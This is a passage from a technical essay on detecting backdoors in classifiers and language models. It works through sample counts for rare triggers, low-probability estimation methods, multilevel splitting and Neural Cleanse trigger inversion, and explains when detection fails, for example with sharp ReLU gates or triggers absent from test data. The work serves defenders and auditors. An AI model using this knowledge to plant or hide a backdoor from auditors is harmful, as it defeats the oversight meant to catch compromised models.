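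At p = 10⁻⁹ it takes 3 billion samples, which is possible only for small models. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compares methods for estimating how often small language models produce particular rare outputs. It gets its reference values by running the models on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs. An output with a probability of 10⁻⁹ would appear about four times in that many inputs.

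The same calculation gives an upper limit on p. If p were above 3/N, N draws would have had a more than 95% chance of including a triggered input. So a defender who sees none in N draws can conclude, with 95% confidence, that p is below 3/N. After 10,000 draws with no triggered input, the limit is 0.0003, or about one in 3,300.

Drug researchers use this rule for side effects that didn't occur in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that it can overstate the frequency of an unobserved side effect. After 100 clean draws, for example, the limit is 3% even if the model has no backdoor. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples of more than 30, and advises researchers to ask how thoroughly a trial looked for side effects before relying on a count of zero.

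Detecting a backdoor also depends on how thoroughly the defender checks each output. If f labels a Southwest plane "truck", someone has to compare the label with the picture to notice the error. If the check catches a triggered input only with probability s, the defender needs 3/(ps) draws, and the upper limit on p after N clean draws rises to 3/(Ns). If the check misses nine out of ten triggered inputs, the defender needs 30 million draws instead of 3 million.

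A defender can also sample possible triggers instead of ordinary inputs, for example by pasting random patches onto photographs. *What Response Marginals Miss* (Hwang and Seok, 2026) analyses this search. If a share r of candidates work, sampling ln(2/δ)/r of them is enough to find a working one with probability 1 − δ, provided each is tested on enough inputs to judge whether it works. Suppose one patch in 1,000 works, working patches succeed on at least 90% of photographs, and the others succeed on at most 10%. For 95% confidence, the paper's formulas give 3,689 patches tested on 40 photographs each, or about 148,000 queries. The number of patches needed grows in proportion to 1/r, just as the number of ordinary inputs needed grows in proportion to 1/p.

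These counts are for blind sampling, and a defender who learns from failed attempts may need far fewer. Hwang and Seok constructed two families of 48 possible backdoored classifiers, each with its own working trigger, and implemented both with networks trained on CIFAR-10. In one family, failed triggers produce wrong labels that quickly narrow down the possibilities, and 5 queries always suffice. In the other, the wrong labels are less informative, and the best strategy needs up to 15 queries. If the defender learns only whether each trigger worked, both families take up to 47. The defender learns only this much when a backdoored model behaves exactly like a clean one until the trigger appears.

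### How many draws it takes to shift an average

Now suppose the defender doesn't look at inputs one at a time, and instead averages a score over all of them. The score could be the component of each example's gradient along some direction in which the trigger is known to push it. Ordinary examples have an average score of zero and a standard deviation of σ, and a triggered example scores higher by Δ on average. The average over n examples then shifts by pΔ, while its standard error is σ/√n. For the shift to equal k standard errors, the defender needs

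n = (kσ/(pΔ))².

The number of samples needed grows with 1/p², so a trigger that is ten times as rare requires a hundred times as many samples. The table below assumes k = 3 and a strong trigger (Δ = 10σ). The last column is for a defender who doesn't know the direction of the shift and has to allow for a million possible directions.

| Trigger probability p | Draws to see one triggered input | Draws to shift an average, direction known | Draws to shift an average, direction unknown |
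|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 900 | 424,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 90,000 | 42 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 90 billion | 42 trillion |

For p = 10⁻⁶, the 90 billion draws include about 90,000 triggered examples, although one would be enough for a defender who recognised it. With only 3 million draws, the expected shift would be less than 0.02 standard errors.

An expected shift of three standard errors doesn't guarantee detection. If the defender raises an alarm at 1.64 standard errors, the false alarm rate is 5% and the detection power is 91%. Raising the threshold to three standard errors nearly eliminates false alarms, but the test then misses the backdoor half the time.

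The defender also needs to know the ordinary average, and usually has to estimate it from clean examples. If the clean and suspect samples are the same size, this doubles the number of draws needed from each source. More seriously, the two samples may differ for reasons unrelated to a backdoor. At p = 10⁻⁶ the shift is a hundred-thousandth of σ, so a slight difference in lighting between two sets of photographs could easily exceed it, and drawing more examples wouldn't remove that difference.

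The 1/p² growth comes from noise in the ordinary examples. If they all scored exactly zero, a single triggered example would make the average differ from zero, and 3/p draws would be enough. Bounds based on Hoeffding's inequality don't distinguish between these cases. For example, Srivastava's bound gives about 99 million samples for estimating a model's expected loss in use to within 0.001 at 95% confidence, even with a perfect probe of the model's internals. That many samples is sufficient, but can be far more than necessary when the loss is constant except on rare inputs.

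When the direction of the shift is unknown, a defender can measure the squared length of the average gradient. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ in each of d directions. Noise alone then gives the average of n gradients a squared length of about dσ²/n, with a standard deviation of √(2d)σ²/n. The trigger adds p²Δ². For this to equal k standard deviations, the defender needs

n = k√(2d) × (σ/(pΔ))².

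With d equal to a million and k = 3, this is about 470 times the number for a known direction. *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-dimensional Gaussians* (2016) analyses this test for Gaussian noise and proves that no other test improves on its √d growth. Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia (2022), in *Gaussian Mean Testing Made Simple*, give a simpler test that grows at the same rate. It splits the sample in half and takes the inner product of the two halves' averages. On average, this product equals the squared length of the shift, which is zero if there is no shift. A defender who also wants to recover the direction needs more draws, on the order of d(σ/(pΔ))², because the error in the average has to be shorter than the shift.

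These formulas assume equal noise in every direction, which is unlikely for the gradients of a trained network. If most of the noise lies in a few directions, a defender can do better by ignoring them, unless the trigger also shifts the gradient in those directions.

### When examining examples one by one works better

A triggered example that scores 10σ is easy to spot on its own. The largest of n ordinary Gaussian scores is usually near σ√(2 ln n), or about 4σ among 3,000 examples and 5.5σ among 3 million. A defender who raises an alarm at 7σ would therefore catch nearly every triggered example with hardly any false alarms, using about 3/p draws. Averaging dilutes the same 10σ across a million examples. Methods that score training examples separately, such as spectral signatures, can avoid this dilution.

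Examining individual scores can work even when the triggered ones don't stand out so clearly. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, study n Gaussian scores, a small fraction of which have a higher mean. When fewer than about √n scores are shifted, and each by less than the size of the largest ordinary score, no sum over all n scores reveals them. Testing the largest score may still work, because the largest shifted score can exceed all the ordinary ones.

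For example, among a million scores with p = 10⁻⁴, about 100 are triggered. Δ must be 30σ for the average to shift by three standard errors. By Donoho and Jin's large-sample formula, a test of the largest score starts to work when Δ is about 2.2σ. They also analyse higher criticism, a test that checks at many thresholds whether more scores exceed the threshold than chance would produce. For large samples, it works wherever any test can, and it doesn't require knowing p or Δ.

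These figures depend on Gaussian noise, which produces almost no extreme outliers. *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (Cai and Wu, 2012) extends the theory to other kinds of noise and shows that the limit of detection depends on how much more likely an extreme score is with the signal than without it. An extreme score is weak evidence of a trigger if ordinary examples often produce one too. Mislabelled or very unusual photographs, for example, can have large parameter gradients for reasons unrelated to an attack.

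Suppose one ordinary example in 100,000 scores above 10σ, and every triggered example does too, with p = 10⁻⁶. Among 3 million examples, about 30 ordinary ones and 3 triggered ones pass the threshold. A person can look through these 33 photographs in a few minutes and may notice that three show Southwest planes with the wrong label. An automatic test that only counts high scores can't distinguish 33 from 30, since the count varies by five or six by chance. The test needs about 90 million examples for the excess to reach three standard deviations, and the defender also has to know the ordinary rate of outliers accurately. That is 30 times the 3 million draws needed to see one triggered input, but only a thousandth of the 90 billion needed to detect the shift in the average.

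Averaging works better when triggered examples are common and their effect is faint. If 10% of examples are triggered and each shifts the score by only σ/2, the shift in the average reaches three standard errors after 3,600 draws. No single example reveals the backdoor, because ordinary scores regularly vary by more than σ/2.

If triggered examples are both rare and faint, it helps to test each trigger on a list of candidates repeatedly. *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) studies a list of M candidates of which at most one is a real trigger, where each query gives a noisy answer. It proves that any test needs on the order of M/β queries, where β measures how much one answer differs, on average, between a real trigger and a harmless candidate. Testing every candidate in turn typically takes about log M times as many queries, because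 among many candidates some will look suspicious by chance.

With a million candidates, Gaussian noise and Δ = σ/2, about 200 queries per candidate, or 200 million in total, are enough for a 5% false alarm rate and 95% detection power. Averaging the results over randomly chosen candidates would take about 36 trillion queries. The smaller total depends on getting a fresh result from each query. The defender can do this with a patch by pasting it onto as many different pictures as necessary, but not with a single photograph, because the classifier gives it the same score every time.

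## Rare under which distribution? Measuring very small trigger probabilities

The number of inputs a defender needs depends on the trigger probability p, which depends on where the inputs come from. The same trigger can be almost impossible in random noise, uncommon in users' messages and certain in the attacker's messages. A backdoor is therefore "low-probability" only relative to a particular input distribution. Many of these probabilities are too small to measure by counting, so researchers have developed ways to estimate them from far fewer samples. Some of these methods use gradients and have trouble with the same kinds of backdoor that gradient searches do.

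### One trigger under several distributions

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, and a backdoor fires when a message starts with a particular person's name, which takes up three tokens. If a defender draws every token uniformly at random, the chance of getting this name is

(1/50,000)³ = 8 × 10⁻¹⁵.

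A service that received a billion such messages a day would take about 340 years, on average, to receive one that triggers the backdoor. But people don't write random tokens. If one real message in ten million starts with the name, p is 10⁻⁷, more than 12 million times as large, and the same service receives about 100 triggering messages a day.

A trigger can also be rarer in real data than in noise. Three tokens that nobody would write together have the same probability of 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ under uniform sampling, but practically zero in users' messages. The difference can be extreme for images. A backdoor that fires on television static has a p close to 1 for uniformly random pixels and close to 0 for photographs.

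Real traffic may include the attacker too. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, model this for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to break its safety rules. They assume that a fraction η of users are attackers and that everyone else contributes practically nothing. If one user in a thousand attacks and between 5% and 25% of attacks succeed, then between 5 and 25 requests in 100,000 end in a violation. For a backdoor that ordinary users can also set off by accident, the corresponding formula is

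p = (1 − η)p₀ + ηa,

where p₀ is the trigger probability for ordinary users and a is the share of the attacker's messages that contain the trigger. The table compares the rare name with a meaningless three-token string.

| Source of the inputs | Rare name | Meaningless string |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random tokens | 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| A fixed test set of 10,000 real messages | 0, almost certainly | 0 |
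| Ordinary users | 10⁻⁷ | practically 0 |
| Traffic with one message in a million from the attacker | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| The attacker alone | 1 | 1 |

Someone who wants to know how often users will set off the backdoor by accident needs the third row. Someone searching for the backdoor can sample from any distribution, even one that doesn't resemble real traffic. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, suggests in *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* that an auditor use a distribution "wide enough" to give every possible input in deployment some probability, however small. Uniform tokens meet this requirement, but they give each input so little probability that sampling would almost never find the trigger. A defender who suspects that the trigger is a name would do much better to take a list of a million names and put each one at the start of an ordinary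 message. This search takes a million queries, though it misses any trigger that isn't on the list.

### Why a limit on each example doesn't make a set rare

The edge-case definition that Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues use limits only the probability of each example, P(x) ≤ p, where P is the data distribution. In high dimensions, almost every input satisfies such a limit. Suppose camera noise randomizes the last binary digit of each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture. Every scene then has 2³⁰⁷² equally likely versions, so no picture has a probability above 2 × 10⁻⁹²⁵. For any p that a defender could care about, an ordinary photo of a frog and a photo of a Southwest plane therefore both count as edge cases.

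An input can be typical even if its individual probability is very low. Suppose a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads, and we toss it 100 times. The most likely single sequence is 100 heads in a row, with a probability of about 7 × 10⁻²³. A particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails is about 11 million times less likely. Yet we would never expect to see 100 heads, and nearly every run has close to 60, because there are so many sequences with about that number of heads.

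The definition also fails if P is read as a probability density, because a density depends on the units. Measuring pixels from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1 divides the density of every picture by 255³⁰⁷², or about 10⁷³⁹³, so a fixed limit is meaningless unless the units are specified. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues also exclude p = 0, arguing that inputs from outside the distribution are easier to detect than rare ones. But p is only an upper limit, so an input with zero probability still satisfies the definition for every positive p.

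Measuring the probability of the whole region avoids these problems. Frog photos make up a tenth of CIFAR-10, even though any particular frog photo has almost zero probability. Likewise, photos of Southwest planes are rare only if their total probability is small.

The paper's evidence of rarity for handwritten digits is a density plot comparing MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with ARDIS, a collection from Swedish church records. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues recorded the second-to-last-layer outputs of a classifier trained on MNIST as it processed ordinary digits. They fitted a Gaussian mixture, a sum of bell-shaped distributions, one for each class, to these outputs. The mixture gives any new picture a log density. The ARDIS digits had much lower densities than MNIST's test digits, and the paper concludes that ARDIS "can be safely viewed as an edge-case example set".

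The plot shows that ARDIS digits are unusual for a network trained on MNIST. But a reviewer of Wang and colleagues' paper asked whether essentially any data from outside MNIST would look the same, including the photographs in CIFAR-10. It probably would, so we can't use the plot to tell a rare kind of digit from something that isn't a digit. The plot also doesn't show how often people will submit an ARDIS seven. These might make up one digit in ten for an archive digitising Swedish parish registers, while a company that reads modern postcodes might never see one.

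### What 50,000 pictures can show

For the other tasks, the argument for rarity is that the examples don't appear in the original dataset. None of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures shows a Southwest plane. By the 3/N rule, this gives 95% confidence that the probability of such a picture is below 3/50,000, or 6 × 10⁻⁵. Under that bound, a service that receives a million photos a day could still get up to 60 of them daily.

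CIFAR-10 could therefore contain no Southwest planes even if the trigger were only uncommon. Their absence can't support the claim that the trigger has "exponentially small measure", which another reviewer questioned, and nobody could collect enough pictures to confirm such a small probability by counting.

Even the limit of 6 × 10⁻⁵ applies only to photographs drawn from the same source as CIFAR-10. A tenth of the training pictures, 5,000, show airplanes. On a website for plane spotters, where nearly every picture shows an airplane, p could be as high as 3/5,000 given the same evidence, which is ten times the CIFAR-10 limit. It could be higher still if plane spotters photograph a different mix of airlines.

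### Estimating a probability too small to sample

Counting how often an event occurs in N samples can't measure a probability far below 1/N, because the event usually won't occur at all. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies other ways to measure such probabilities. Wu and Hilton use the term *low-probability estimation* for the task of estimating how often a model's output has a given yes-or-no property when its inputs are drawn from a given distribution.

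They tested four methods for estimating the probability that a model's top choice for the next token is a particular target, using small language models with one, two and four layers. They used eight input distributions, including strings of hexadecimal digits, Python code ending in a colon and random English words, and drew each token independently. For each distribution they chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could use about as much computation as running the model on 2¹⁶ (65,536) inputs. Even for the most common targets, that many random inputs would produce the target less than once on average. They estimated the reference probabilities from 2³² random inputs.

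Two of the methods use *importance sampling*, which draws inputs from an altered distribution Q that makes the rare event common and then corrects for the alteration. If P is the original distribution, then

P(event) = E_Q[1_event(x) × P(x)/Q(x)].

For example, suppose a trigger word occurs in one input in a million, and Q puts it into one in ten without changing anything else. Each triggered sample then has weight 10⁻⁶/0.1 = 10⁻⁵. About 100 of 1,000 samples from Q will contain the trigger, so the estimate is about 100 × 10⁻⁵/1,000 = 10⁻⁶, with a relative error of around 10%. Plain sampling would need about 100 million inputs for the same accuracy.

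It is hard to find a good Q without knowing the word, so Wu and Hilton use input gradients. At each position in the text, the gradient gives a linear estimate of how much each possible replacement token would raise the target's score. Their simpler method averages these estimates over many inputs and makes tokens with higher averages exponentially more likely. Because it treats every position separately, it can't represent a target that becomes likely only when, say, the last two tokens match. The other method scores whole inputs. It takes a random walk through possible texts, favouring those with a high target score, and uses gradients to propose which token to change next.

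The remaining two methods use *activation extrapolation*. They fit a distribution to the model's internal activations or output scores on ordinary inputs, then calculate how often that distribution would produce the target, so they don't need to find an input that does. The simpler method treats the gap between the target's score and the highest score as Gaussian. The better one, quadratic logit decomposition, takes each activation vector from just before the output, splits it into two uncorrelated parts, and treats the parts as independent. Any first part can then be combined with any second part, so n real samples yield n² artificial ones, or about 4.3 billion from 65,536 samples.

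Wu and Hilton measured errors with the Itakura–Saito loss. If r is the true probability divided by the estimate, the loss is

r − ln r − 1.

The loss is zero for a perfect estimate, about 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high and about 6.7 for one ten times too low. (A footnote in ARC's post inverts the ratio, but the loss was chosen because it rewards honest estimates, and the inverted form wouldn't.) An estimate of zero has infinite loss, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted curve. After this adjustment, both forms of importance sampling did better than quadratic logit decomposition. The Gaussian method was barely better than giving the same answer for every target. Treating positions separately worked best on the smaller models, and the random walk on the larger ones.

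These experiments didn't involve backdoors. The target tokens were rare by chance, and nobody had designed the models to show no sign of them on ordinary inputs. Activation extrapolation can work even when finding a triggering input is infeasible. ARC gives the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic hash. No known method can feasibly find an input with a given hash, but treating the output as random makes it easy to estimate the probability of that hash. However, if a backdoor leaves no trace in the activations on ordinary inputs, neither fitting a distribution to those activations nor recombining their parts will reveal it.

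The defender also has to specify in advance which event to measure. For the Southwest backdoor, the event is a wrong "truck", which the defender can't identify from the output alone. About a tenth of CIFAR-10's pictures are trucks, so a p of 10⁻⁵ would hardly change how often the model outputs "truck".

### What followed in 2025 and 2026

The adjustment before scoring affected the results, but Parulekar and Liu point out that it relies on the true probabilities, which a defender wouldn't have. They propose a loss that stays finite when the estimate is zero and lets the user choose how much more heavily to penalize underestimates than overestimates. On the same models and input distributions, unadjusted importance sampling often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens. Quadratic logit decomposition avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, most of all for the rarest targets. Parulekar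 and Liu's own method, which samples activations instead of text, was less biased but more erratic from one token to the next. It did better than quadratic logit decomposition when the loss penalized both kinds of error about equally, but worse when the loss penalized underestimates much more. An auditor worried about missing a backdoor might reasonably prefer quadratic logit decomposition because it tends to overestimate.

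The reference values for the rarest targets are uncertain because they are based on only a few hits. At a probability of 10⁻⁹, Parulekar and Liu estimate the standard error at 48% of the reference value.

Other researchers extrapolate from one set of queries to a larger one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses the riskiest queries in an evaluation set to predict how risk grows as a model answers more queries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the risk of each query and calculates the chance that at least one of n future queries exceeds a danger threshold. If a share F of queries stays below the threshold, this chance is 1 − Fⁿ. When one query in a million exceeds the threshold, the chance that at least one of a million queries does is 63%. These forecasts assume that future queries resemble the evaluated ones, which is false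 when an attacker sends a trigger that never appeared in the evaluation.

ARC itself turned towards theory. Eric (2025), in *ARC progress update*, describes a new focus on outperforming random sampling as a way to understand what networks output. The talk *Low probability estimation* presents the underlying conjecture that an algorithm using a network's internal structure can estimate anything at least as well as random sampling can. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) achieves this for wide networks with random weights, but its method has good guarantees only for untrained networks. To extend it, the paper suggests treating trained weights as a structured part plus a random part. A backdoor would belong to the structured part, and the theory for that part has not yet been worked out.

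### Reaching a rare event through intermediate levels

*Multilevel splitting* breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) traces the technique to a paper from 1951. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted it to neural networks. It needs a score s(x) that is negative on ordinary inputs and reaches zero when the event occurs. The procedure is:

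1. Draw N inputs at random and compute their scores.
2. Set a level that the top 10% of the scores reach.
3. Discard the inputs below the level and copy the others until there are N again.
4. Move each copy many times in small random steps, rejecting steps that fall below the level and keeping the copies faithful to the input distribution.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches zero.

The estimate is the product of the fractions that survived:

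P(s ≥ 0) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ 0 | s ≥ L_{K−1}).

Estimating a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes about nine levels. In one experiment, Webb and colleagues used 10,000 inputs and 1,000 steps per input at each level. With those settings, nine levels require about 90 million evaluations of the network, compared with the 3 billion that plain sampling needs.

That experiment used a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal methods had shown that the network could violate 172 of the 500 properties it was supposed to have. Multilevel splitting found violations of all 172, typically in about three seconds each. Plain sampling took about three minutes per property, used 10 billion samples and still missed eight.

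Splitting works only if the score rises before the event occurs. Suppose each correct token in the three-token name raises the model's score a little. A search can find one correct token, keep it and look for the next. If each draw has a 1 in 50,000 chance of producing the correct token, this takes about 150,000 draws on average. If the model responds only when all three tokens are present, the search cannot identify them one at a time, and the average rises to 1/(8 × 10⁻¹⁵), or 125 trillion draws. Gradient-based importance sampling has the same problem, because the gradient does not point towards a correct token that has no effect alone.

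The procedure gets stuck when every ordinary input has exactly the same score. All N inputs then reach the level, so the surviving fraction is 1 and the level never rises. Webb and colleagues stop a run once its estimate falls below a chosen minimum, but here the estimate stays at 1, so that rule never ends the run. Their unbiasedness guarantee doesn't cover this case because it requires the scores to have a continuous distribution.

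A real classifier seldom gives two inputs exactly the same score. The "truck" score of a frog photo changes a little with every pixel, so the levels rise, but the search may move towards pictures that look somewhat like ordinary trucks. If a partial Southwest livery doesn't raise the score, nothing steers the search towards one.

A better score can make a seemingly impossible search practical. In the repaired two-neuron example, splitting makes no progress when it uses the output as its score, but with the value before the ReLU it would need about 141 levels to reach a region with a probability of 10⁻¹⁴¹. At 10,000 inputs and 1,000 steps per level, that is about 1.4 billion evaluations, which is feasible for such a tiny network. The stopping rule would also have to allow probabilities that small. In one experiment, Webb and colleagues set the minimum probability to exp(−250), or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹,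 which would make this search stop early and return zero. They warn that their method may fail against an adversary because the inputs of interest may have a total probability below the minimum, or even exactly zero.

*SCARCE* learns the score from examples instead of relying on an expert to design it. Wang, Dong and colleagues run known failures and known normal inputs through a network, then score new inputs by how close their internal representations are to those of the failures. For jailbreaks of a language model, the resulting estimates were within 2.6% of the reference values on average, although the reference values were uncertain by about 28%. With the same score and calibration, the error rose to about 42% on a different style of jailbreak. Recalibrating with labelled examples of the new style brought it down to 2.9%. A defender looking for an unknown backdoor has no labelled examples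 of its trigger, so can't recalibrate this way.

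## Searching for an image trigger by gradient descent

Trigger inversion uses the input gradient to search for a single pattern that makes a classifier assign the same label to many different pictures. The search can fail because the gradient is too weak to lead to the trigger, or because it leads to a pattern that causes misclassification but that nobody planted. The method also assumes that the trigger can be pasted onto any picture, which isn't true when the trigger is, for example, a Southwest plane.

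### How Neural Cleanse recovers a patch

The Neural Cleanse method of Wang, Yao and colleagues examines one possible target class at a time. For a class t it looks for a pattern Δ, which gives every pixel a colour, and a mask m, which gives every pixel an opacity between 0 and 1. Adding them to a picture x changes each pixel to

x′ = (1 − m)x + mΔ.

The original pixel stays where the mask is 0, and the pattern covers it completely where the mask is 1. Starting from a set of clean pictures, the method uses gradient descent on m and Δ to minimise

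(average of ℓ(f(x′), t) over the clean pictures) + λ × (sum of m over all pixels).

The first term is small when the classifier f assigns the altered pictures to t. The second penalises the size of the mask, which steers the search towards small triggers. Wang, Yao and colleagues adjust the weight λ during the search so that applying the same mask and pattern to every clean picture puts more than 99% of them in class t.

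The defender repeats this for every class and compares the mask sizes. If the attacker planted a 4-by-4 patch that sends any picture to "truck", a mask of size 16 is enough for "truck", while the other classes usually need larger ones. To decide whether a mask is abnormally small, the method takes the median size and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the sizes from their median. The anomaly index of a class is

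|size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD).

The method flags a class if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when mask sizes are normally distributed.

For example, suppose nine classes have masks of size 60, 65, 70 and so on up to 100, and the mask for "truck" has size 12. The median is 77.5 and the MAD is 12.5 (18.5 after scaling), so "truck" has an index of 65.5/18.5, or about 3.5. The next highest index is 1.2.

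In the original tests, Neural Cleanse correctly separated six backdoored models, which all had an index above 3, from their clean versions, which all stayed below 2. Four of the backdoored models had a white square as the trigger, covering about 1% of the picture, and poisoned examples made up 10% to 20% of the added training mix. The other two came from a different team and had triggers covering 7% of the picture. These results are now mainly of historical interest because the test was very small and its solid, conspicuous triggers made it easy.

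The method also flagged 23 uninfected classes in a backdoored face recogniser with 1,283 classes, but no class in the clean version of the same recogniser had an index above 2. If mask sizes were normally distributed, about 2.3% of uninfected classes would fall below the threshold by chance, or 29 in a model of this size, so the normal distribution is a poor guide here. It would also imply that about one in five clean models with ten classes sets off a false alarm. A defender who needs a reliable false alarm rate should measure it on models known to be clean.

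Searching every class of the face recogniser took 5.2 hours, at 14.6 seconds per class, though stopping unpromising searches early cut this to 1.3 hours. If the trigger works only on pictures from one class, the defender has to search every ordered pair of classes. The face recogniser's 1,283 classes make about 1.6 million pairs, compared with 90 for a model with ten classes, and searching them all would take nine months at the same speed. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* describes a faster method, K-Arm, which spends most of its time on the classes whose masks are shrinking fastest. It cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with earlier methods.

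### Why a patch that never occurs can be easy to find

Wang, Yao and colleagues chose the white squares so that they wouldn't occur in natural pictures, which made their trigger probability practically zero. The search found the squares anyway because the networks had learned to respond to imperfect copies.

The recovered triggers were imperfect copies of the planted ones. On the digit classifier, the recovered mask had size 12, compared with 16 for the planted mask, and was missing several pixels of the square. On one of the face recognisers, it had size 171 instead of 576. In the two models from the other team, the recovered masks were in a different part of the picture from the planted ones and about 11 and 6 times smaller. All the recovered triggers still worked on more than 97.5% of pictures.

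If twelve of the sixteen pixels are enough to set off the backdoor, eight of them may already raise the target's score a little. In that case, a gradient computed before the backdoor fires shows which pixels to change, and it covers all pixels at once.

In *Gradient Shaping*, Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2023) measured this tolerance using the *trigger effective radius*, the smallest change to the trigger's pixels that alters the classifier's output, averaged over many triggered pictures. A backdoor with a large radius still fires when the trigger is quite badly distorted.

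They compared ten kinds of backdoor attack on CIFAR-10, with ten backdoored and ten clean models for each. They scored Neural Cleanse by its AUC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Attacks with a larger radius tended to have higher AUCs, and differences in radius accounted for about 60% of the variation in AUC between attacks (r² = 0.60).

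With only ten attacks, a standard 95% confidence interval for r² runs from about 0.08 to 0.89, so the data support a positive relationship but leave its strength very uncertain. The attacks also differ in other ways, such as the size and visibility of the trigger. However, Zhu and colleagues found that giving the same trigger a narrower radius weakens inversion, and that smaller search steps don't make up for it.

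They also offer a theorem on the chance that the search converges. It concerns a function on an interval from a to b, made up of straight pieces, with a basin around the trigger. Let q be the chance that a random start lies outside the basin, and let h be the chance that a step from outside lands inside it. The steps are small enough that a search in the basin stays there. The chance that the search is in the basin after n steps is then

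1 − q(1 − h)ⁿ.

In the paper's notation, q is 1/(B₁(b − a)) and h is B₁B₂. The printed formula is wrong. It contains the factor (4 − B₁B₂)ⁿ, which grows at least as fast as 3ⁿ because B₁B₂ is a probability, so the calculated chance of success soon becomes negative. The proof uses a shortcut for matrix powers that doesn't hold for its matrix. The corrected formula above follows from the paper's set-up.

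Suppose the basin covers 5% of the interval and each step from outside has a 1% chance of entering it. The search then has a 65% chance of reaching the basin within 100 steps. If the basin covers 0.1% of the interval and each step has a 0.02% chance of entering it, the chance of reaching it within 100 steps is 2%.

A wider basin therefore catches more starting points and more steps. But the theorem treats each step from outside the basin as a new random draw with the same chance of success, and gradient descent doesn't work that way. On a flat stretch h is zero, so further steps achieve nothing and the defender has to restart elsewhere. A search that settles in the wrong basin also stays there.

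An appendix to the paper extends the argument to many dimensions and shows that the search converges more slowly when the gradient changes more abruptly. This result assumes that a search can come to rest only at the best possible value, which rules out flat regions and wrong basins. It therefore describes how fast a successful search converges, but not how often a search succeeds.

### When the slope is too small to compute

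A network's response can be smooth everywhere and still give a search nothing to follow. Let z measure how strongly the trigger appears in a picture, and suppose the classifier's probability for the target class is

r(z) = sigmoid(s(z − z₀)), where sigmoid(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ).

The probability r reaches one half at the threshold z₀, and s sets how sharply it rises there. The slope of r is s × r(1 − r). At a distance D below the threshold, the slope is roughly s × exp(−sD) when sD is large. The table compares a gentle response with a sharp one for a search that starts 10 units below the threshold.

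| | s = 1 | s = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance over which the probability rises from 1% to 99% | 9.2 | 0.46 |
| Slope of the probability at the start | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁸⁶ |
| The same slope in 32-bit arithmetic | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0 |
| Slope of the logit at the start | 1 | 20 |

Neural networks commonly use 32-bit numbers, and the smallest positive one is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵. For s = 20, the slope of the probability rounds to zero beyond a distance of about 5.3 units. A search that starts farther away than this and follows the rounded slope never moves, even though the exact slope points in the right direction.

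The *logit* is the value s(z − z₀) passed to the sigmoid. Its slope is s at every distance, so the sharper response gives a stronger signal. Neural Cleanse benefits from this because it minimises the cross-entropy loss, −ln r, whose slope is −s(1 − r), or almost exactly −20 at the start. The program has to compute this loss directly from the logit, because computing the probability first rounds it to zero and makes the loss infinite. A squared-error loss, (1 − r)², doesn't help, because its slope contains the vanishing factor r(1 − r).

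A ReLU gate like the one in the two-neuron example, by contrast, has exactly zero slope below its threshold, so neither higher precision nor another loss function can recover a direction. In a deep network, the part that recognises the trigger may feed into a ReLU many layers before the output, and then the logit itself can be flat in the trigger's direction. The recovered patches suggest that ordinary training on a patch seldom produces such a sharp cut-off, but they don't rule one out in a network whose weights an attacker has edited.

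Even a strong gradient may not lead to the trigger, because ordinary truck features and faint patterns that mean nothing to a person also raise the logit for "truck".

### Patterns that nobody planted

Gradient descent can fool a network that has no backdoor, and one step may be enough. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved this for networks with random weights. Their network has d inputs and k hidden neurons:

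f(x) = (1/√k) Σ aᵢ ψ(wᵢ·x).

The weights wᵢ are random vectors of length about 1, each aᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and ψ is the activation function, such as ReLU. The sign of f gives the class.

For an input x of length √d, both f(x) and the length of its gradient are typically around 1. The gradient stays nearly constant until the input has moved a distance comparable to √d. Over shorter distances f is therefore nearly linear, and a step along or against the gradient can flip its sign with a length that doesn't grow with d. For a CIFAR-10 picture d is 3,072, so the input has length about 55. If a step of length 2 is enough, it changes the picture by less than 4% of its length.

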